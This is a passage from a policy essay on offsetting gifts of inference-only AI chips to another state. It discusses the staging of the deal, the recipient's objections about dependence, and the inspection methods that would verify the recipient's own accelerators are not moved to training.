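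Surrender works well in stages, because State B can't switch off 6,000 accelerators until their replacements are running. But exchanging 600 of its accelerators for every 1,000 accelerators' worth of given chips would leave State B with spare accelerators partway through. After six deliveries, the gift could free all 6,000, while State B would have surrendered only 3,600. If the deal broke down then, State B could move the other 2,400 to training and add 1,920 training equivalents.

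Exchanging them one for one in the first six deliveries would avoid this. The state would surrender 1,000 accelerators each time, then receive the last four deliveries without giving up any more. It could not increase its training at any point unless it cut its services. But its inference capacity would not rise until the seventh delivery, so it would bear the risk that the supplier stopped after the sixth. The two sides could settle on a ratio in between, or a third country could hold the surrendered accelerators until the last delivery arrived.

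The larger weakness is that the state has much less reason to comply after the last delivery. The supplier can extend its influence by withholding spare parts and software updates, or by promising replacements as the chips wear out. The MIRI draft notes that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a state that depended on replacements would have to consider the next shipment fairly soon.

The agreement should also specify what happens if the state leaves. Under the MIRI draft, a departing member has 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters. That would be too long for an offset, because in that time State B's additional 2,400 training equivalents could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for thirty runs at the draft's limit. A shorter period would be disruptive if it also applied to the chips used by the state's hospitals and schools, so the agreement might require the state to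 stop any additional training at once but allow a year for returning the given chips.

### Objections from the recipient

A recipient may fear that the gift will make it dependent on the supplier, and some suppliers want that dependence. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, supports the sales partly because they would keep leading Chinese AI companies reliant on American technology. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, by the British think tank BISI, suggests that China was weighing the additional compute against the risk that the United States could exploit this reliance in a future conflict.

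China's behaviour in 2026 is consistent with that reading. According to CNAS, customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told companies not to buy them "unless necessary". Companies evidently still wanted them, as Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips in the quarter before it announced that shipments had stopped. Fear of dependence may not have been Beijing's only motive, because CNAS also thinks the ambiguity kept up demand for Chinese chips and helped Beijing in negotiations.

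The choice of offset affects how dependent State B becomes on the given chips. If it surrenders 6,000 accelerators and the given chips later stop working, it has 2,000 left for services that used to need 8,000. Restoring those services would mean moving 6,000 accelerators from training, half the training fleet. Under a training cap, it would still have 8,000 of its own accelerators on inference and could carry on as it did before the gift. Sealing is in between, since the state could recover its accelerators if the supplier broke the agreement.

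Renting creates the most dependence. The United States treated remote access as outside export controls for almost 18 years, then gave existing providers 90 days to get a licence. A state that had built its public services on rented compute would want a much longer notice period, written into a treaty that one government could not change alone. Such terms can reduce the danger, but they also reduce the supplier's power to enforce the offset. The two sides have to agree on how long the state could manage if the supplier withdrew, and the state would probably refuse a supplier that insisted on being able to cut it off overnight.

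The other main objection is that State B would cap its training while the supplier, which probably trains far more, would accept no cap. The supplier can reply that an offset only removes the additional training that its gift makes possible, and that State B can refuse the gift and train as much as it likes. This is a fair answer if the cap leaves room for the growth State B would have had without the gift. If the cap stays at 12,000 when it would otherwise have reached 24,000 in a year, State B gives up much more than the gift added.

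A recipient also has reason to ask whether the supplier wants an offset or a permanent lead. BIS explains that the conditions on H200 exports are partly meant to ensure that the buyer's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". State B could reasonably reject such a limit on its rank even if it accepted a limit on substitution.

The MIRI draft goes further towards equality, because its training limits apply to every member, including the United States and China. But it gives those two countries control of its executive council, where each can veto decisions, and their inspectors have to approve every monitored training run. The draft justifies this as a reflection of who has most of the power over AI. A smaller state may agree that the two countries hold most of this power and still object to writing that into a treaty.

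A supplier could meet part of the objection by letting State B inspect some of the supplier's data centres, or by accepting a limit on its own largest training runs. It could also let the offset expire when the given chips wear out, because they would no longer free the state's accelerators by running its services.

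## Checking that the recipient keeps its commitment

Whichever offset the two sides choose, the supplier has to monitor the accelerators the recipient already had, because the chips it was given can't usefully train models. For State B, that means 20,000 general-purpose accelerators in its own data centres, plus any it rents elsewhere. Inspectors first need a record of how the state used these accelerators before the gift, then a count, and then evidence of how it uses them now.

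### Fixing the baseline

A training cap or a serving minimum needs a starting figure, and the state gains by distorting it. Suppose State B hears that a gift is likely and moves 2,000 accelerators from inference to training before anyone measures, letting its chatbot slow down for a few weeks. The negotiators then set the training cap at 14,000 instead of 12,000, or the serving minimum at 6,000 instead of 8,000. When the given chips arrive, the chatbot speeds up again, and an inspector who compares the original fleet before and after delivery finds no change in how it is used. State B could also report 14,000 accelerators in training when only 12,000 are there, and move the other 2,000 later.

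The baseline should therefore cover a period before the state had reason to expect a gift, and use records made at the time for other purposes, such as electricity bills, rental contracts and service logs. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record chip-hours, accelerator types and power use for billing. Those records don't cover accelerators in a state's own buildings, however. Averaging over three months makes a brief shift less useful, because moving 2,000 accelerators for one week changes a 13-week average by only about 150.

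An old baseline creates a different error if the fleet is growing. If State B doubles its fleet every year, it used about 8,500 accelerators for training and 5,700 for inference six months ago. Those figures would make a training cap too strict and a serving minimum too lax, so the negotiators should scale them up by the growth shown in the earlier records.

The supplier can also discourage the state from understating its serving by basing the size of the gift on the same figure. If State B reports only 4,000 of its 6,000 transferable accelerators, it receives chips that can do the work of 4,000. It could then move the other 2,000 to training unnoticed, but would end up with 10,000 accelerators' worth of inference instead of 14,000. A state that badly wanted to train might accept less inference, so the supplier would still need the records.

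### Counting and locating accelerators

The state next gives inspectors a list of its AI chips, with the serial number, site and owner of each. The inspectors visit the sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If 1,000 of the 20,000 listed chips are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This check can't reveal chips that the state left off the list.

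Cameras can watch the chips between visits, and location checks may eventually replace some visits. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracts the chip's secret key could make another device reply in the chip's place.

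Neither method finds rented accelerators. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes renting data centres in other countries as a way around checks that depend on tracking hardware. To find them, the supplier would need billing records from every cloud company the state uses, because each company sees only the computing it rents to the state.

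Inspectors should also count the chips State B was given. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that a state receiving chips would have to guard against resale in a way that others can verify. If State B passed some of its chips to a neighbour, they could free up accelerators in a country that had not agreed to an offset.

### Comparing declared serving with records of use

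Inspectors can check a surrender of accelerators or a cap on ownership by counting the accelerators, as long as the state has declared all of them. To check a training cap or a serving minimum, they also need to know what the accelerators are doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80 percent of its compute for inference while its whole data centre works on one large training run.

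Serving a model to users is easier to check than most computing work because requests come in from outside the data centre and answers go back out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world instead of each chip. Inspectors could use records of this traffic to estimate how many accelerators the service needs.

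Suppose a trial shows that each of State B's own accelerators generates 1,000 tokens a second on typical requests. After the gift, the state's services generate 12 million tokens a second, and logs from the donated chips account for 9 million. The state's own accelerators must be generating the other 3 million, which takes 3,000 of them. If the state says that all 8,000 of its accelerators are serving requests, inspectors should ask what the other 5,000 are doing. Some may be held in reserve for the busiest hours, so the inspectors need records for the whole day.

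The state could also send itself fake requests and keep the answers as training data. To rule this out, inspectors would have to distinguish real users from the developer's own programs, preferably by checking account or payment records rather than private conversations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that 15 of 20 methods for overseeing inference already have commercial technology behind them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself. A state with an AI programme as large as State C's might well fit that description.

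### Accounting for the remaining hours

Inspectors then add up the computation they have verified and subtract it from the total the accelerators could have done. Researchers call this compute accounting. The version in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also uses proof that some chips were idle, because an idle chip would otherwise look like one being used in secret.

State B's 20,000 accelerators provide 14.6 million accelerator-hours a month. If inspectors can explain 95 percent of those hours, the remaining 730,000 are equivalent to 1,000 accelerators running all month. That is a third of the 3,000 accelerators the state would move to training without an offset, and enough for one training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Harack and colleagues consider a foolproof system that covers only 80 percent of a state's hardware, and say that whether the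 uncovered 20 percent is acceptable depends on the purpose of the agreement. It would be unacceptable here, because 4,000 accelerators would be uncovered.

The state can also make permitted work look larger than it is. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 10^25 operations in theory but 1.5 × 10^25 in practice, because the chips repeat some calculations to save memory. A developer could claim to have repeated calculations when it hadn't, and use the time for something else. This matters less for a cap on total training, because those hours already count toward it. The greater danger is that the state exaggerates how many accelerators its chatbot needs, so inspectors should repeat the throughput trial whenever the state changes its model or software.

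Inspectors have to repeat these checks at every delivery and make some unannounced visits in between, because an operator can move accelerators overnight. Each delivery also raises the number of accelerators that the gift could free for other uses, so the number left over may be acceptable after the first delivery but too large after the fifth.

### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart review the main methods and estimate how feasible each one is and how long it would take to prepare. Ansari also reviews them and rates each on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

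| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites and counting chips | High, under 1 year | Deployable now |
| Checking location by signal delay | High, 2–4 years | Near-term |
| Accounting for chip use | Medium, under 1 year | Metering on the chip needs research |
| Recognising work from power and similar measurements | High, under 2 years, with temporary access to code | Deployable if the operator cooperates |
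| Limiting links between groups of chips | High, under 1 year | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative on the chip |

Under an agreement that began today, states could therefore enforce a surrender or an ownership cap much more reliably than a training cap. Harack and colleagues similarly think states could verify an agreement to share AI chips now, provided the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on what data centres compute.

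The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more optimistic and lists the division of compute between training and inference among what people can verify today or soon. The difference probably comes from how much access each source assumes. Harack and colleagues assume that even very secret uses of AI need checking, whereas the board includes audits that depend on some access and trust. A state that wants the chips may let inspectors read the code running on its accelerators, which needs no new technology, but it may refuse if the same data centres do military work.

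Limits on the links between groups of chips deserve particular attention because inspectors could check them without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider groups of 128 chips and a model with 405 billion weights. In conventional training, each group would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second, while inference needs only about 85 kilobytes of text a second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit a second, which they calculate would slow training across groups about a hundredfold, even with training methods that need far less communication.

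Loading the model through such a link would take about 75 days, so the operator would occasionally need to run it at full speed. A government could undo the limit by changing the network equipment. Small experiments could still run within each group of 128 chips.

### New sensors in 2026

Two studies from late 2026 improve the prospects for checking how a chip is used from outside it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. Software learned the pattern of current during permitted work and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

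It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, sensors on 8,000 accelerators would raise about 22,000 false alarms a day, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. Inspectors couldn't investigate that many, but they could fit sensors to a sample of the accelerators or ignore isolated alarms. The test also used a single chip and a model with only 168 million weights.

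This method also needs a baseline free of training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden training. It still detected undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. Inspectors would have to see what code was running while they made the baseline recordings.

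*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a power meter for a whole data centre. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes power use rise and fall at the same pace. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs. An operator could try to disguise a run by sharply varying the amount of work in each step, but over a day the method still detected at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale training tests, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. At those rates, an operator who escaped detection would still lose roughly half to three-quarters of the training its chips could otherwise do.

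These results apply to one dominant run. The simulated data centre had small training jobs in the background even when its main work was inference, so the study doesn't show that a meter would detect State B using its freed accelerators for scattered experiments.

### Signs of a breach

| Sign | Possible breach | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving falls on the old accelerators | The state has moved them to training | Demand fell, or better software needs fewer chips | Total tokens served, and whether the accelerators are idle |
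| Power at a serving site rises and falls about once a second | A large training run | Another job with a regular cycle | The code running at the time |
| Users wait longer although the given chips have spare capacity | The state has taken accelerators away from the service | A fault, or a new model that needs more compute | Maintenance records and a new throughput trial |
| Listed accelerators are missing | The state has moved them to a hidden site | Repairs or a clerical error | Repair records and the chips themselves |
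| A new model seems to need more compute than the state declared | Undeclared training | Better methods, or training on another model's output | A partial repeat of the declared run |

The first sign, a fall in output from the old accelerators, will be common because the inference-only chips are supposed to take over some of their work. Suppose output from State B's old accelerators falls from 8 million tokens a second to 5 million. If the state's total output also falls by 3 million, its users are probably asking for less. If the total stays the same and the inference-only chips produce 3 million more, the work has moved to them, and inspectors need to find out what 3,000 of the old accelerators are now doing. Leaving them idle would comply with a training cap but would break a serving minimum, unless the agreement allows for changes in demand.

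### Responses to a suspected breach

Koopmanschap and Barten analyse how to detect violations but not how to respond to them. The first response should cause little disruption, because false alarms are inevitable and a supplier that stopped deliveries after each one would wreck the agreement. If each site's meter raised a false alarm on one day in a thousand, as in the data-centre simulations, 50 sites would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

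If the supplier suspects a breach, it could first ask for an explanation, then send inspectors, then withhold the next delivery, and finally withdraw spare parts and software updates. The agreement should set short deadlines, such as three days for the explanation and four for the inspection, because State B's additional training capacity could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about twelve days. It should also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that parties could presume a violation from such a refusal, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

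The threat of withholding deliveries weakens as fewer chips remain to be delivered. Suppose State B receives its 10,000 accelerators in ten equal deliveries. After the third, it could move 3,000 accelerators to training but would risk losing the remaining 7,000. After the sixth, it could move 6,000 and would risk only 4,000, and after the tenth it would risk none. Making the last deliveries larger would help. The supplier can't count on getting delivered chips back because, as Harack and colleagues point out, a state that leaves an agreement may seize hardware on its territory.

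A remote off-switch would restore some of that influence. Ansari says the technology still needs research, and expects many states to reject a switch that gives a single authority so much power. Several governments could share control of it, though nobody has worked out the details. A supplier might also hesitate to use the switch, because turning off chips that run hospital services would harm people who had no part in the breach.

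### Undeclared accelerators

Inspectors could find that State B has kept every promise while it trains on accelerators they don't know about. If State B has another 4,000 undeclared accelerators doing inference that the given chips could take over, the substitution effect rises from 2,400 to 4,000, just as it would with an order for 4,000 more serving accelerators. Surrendering 6,000 accelerators would no longer cancel the effect, and a cap on declared training would not limit it at all.

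Undeclared accelerators would matter most for State A, whose estimate of zero depends on its having none at all.

Finding a site of this size is difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones have cooling equipment like that of hospitals and hotels, and in one test a classifier missed every site below 10 megawatts. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors would probably know about large clusters but not necessarily small secret ones.

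Sales records are more promising. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace many of the rest and leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is still fifty times State B's declared fleet. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking new chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. The supplier would depend more on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find chips already sold. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know about the hidden chips and how loyal those people are.
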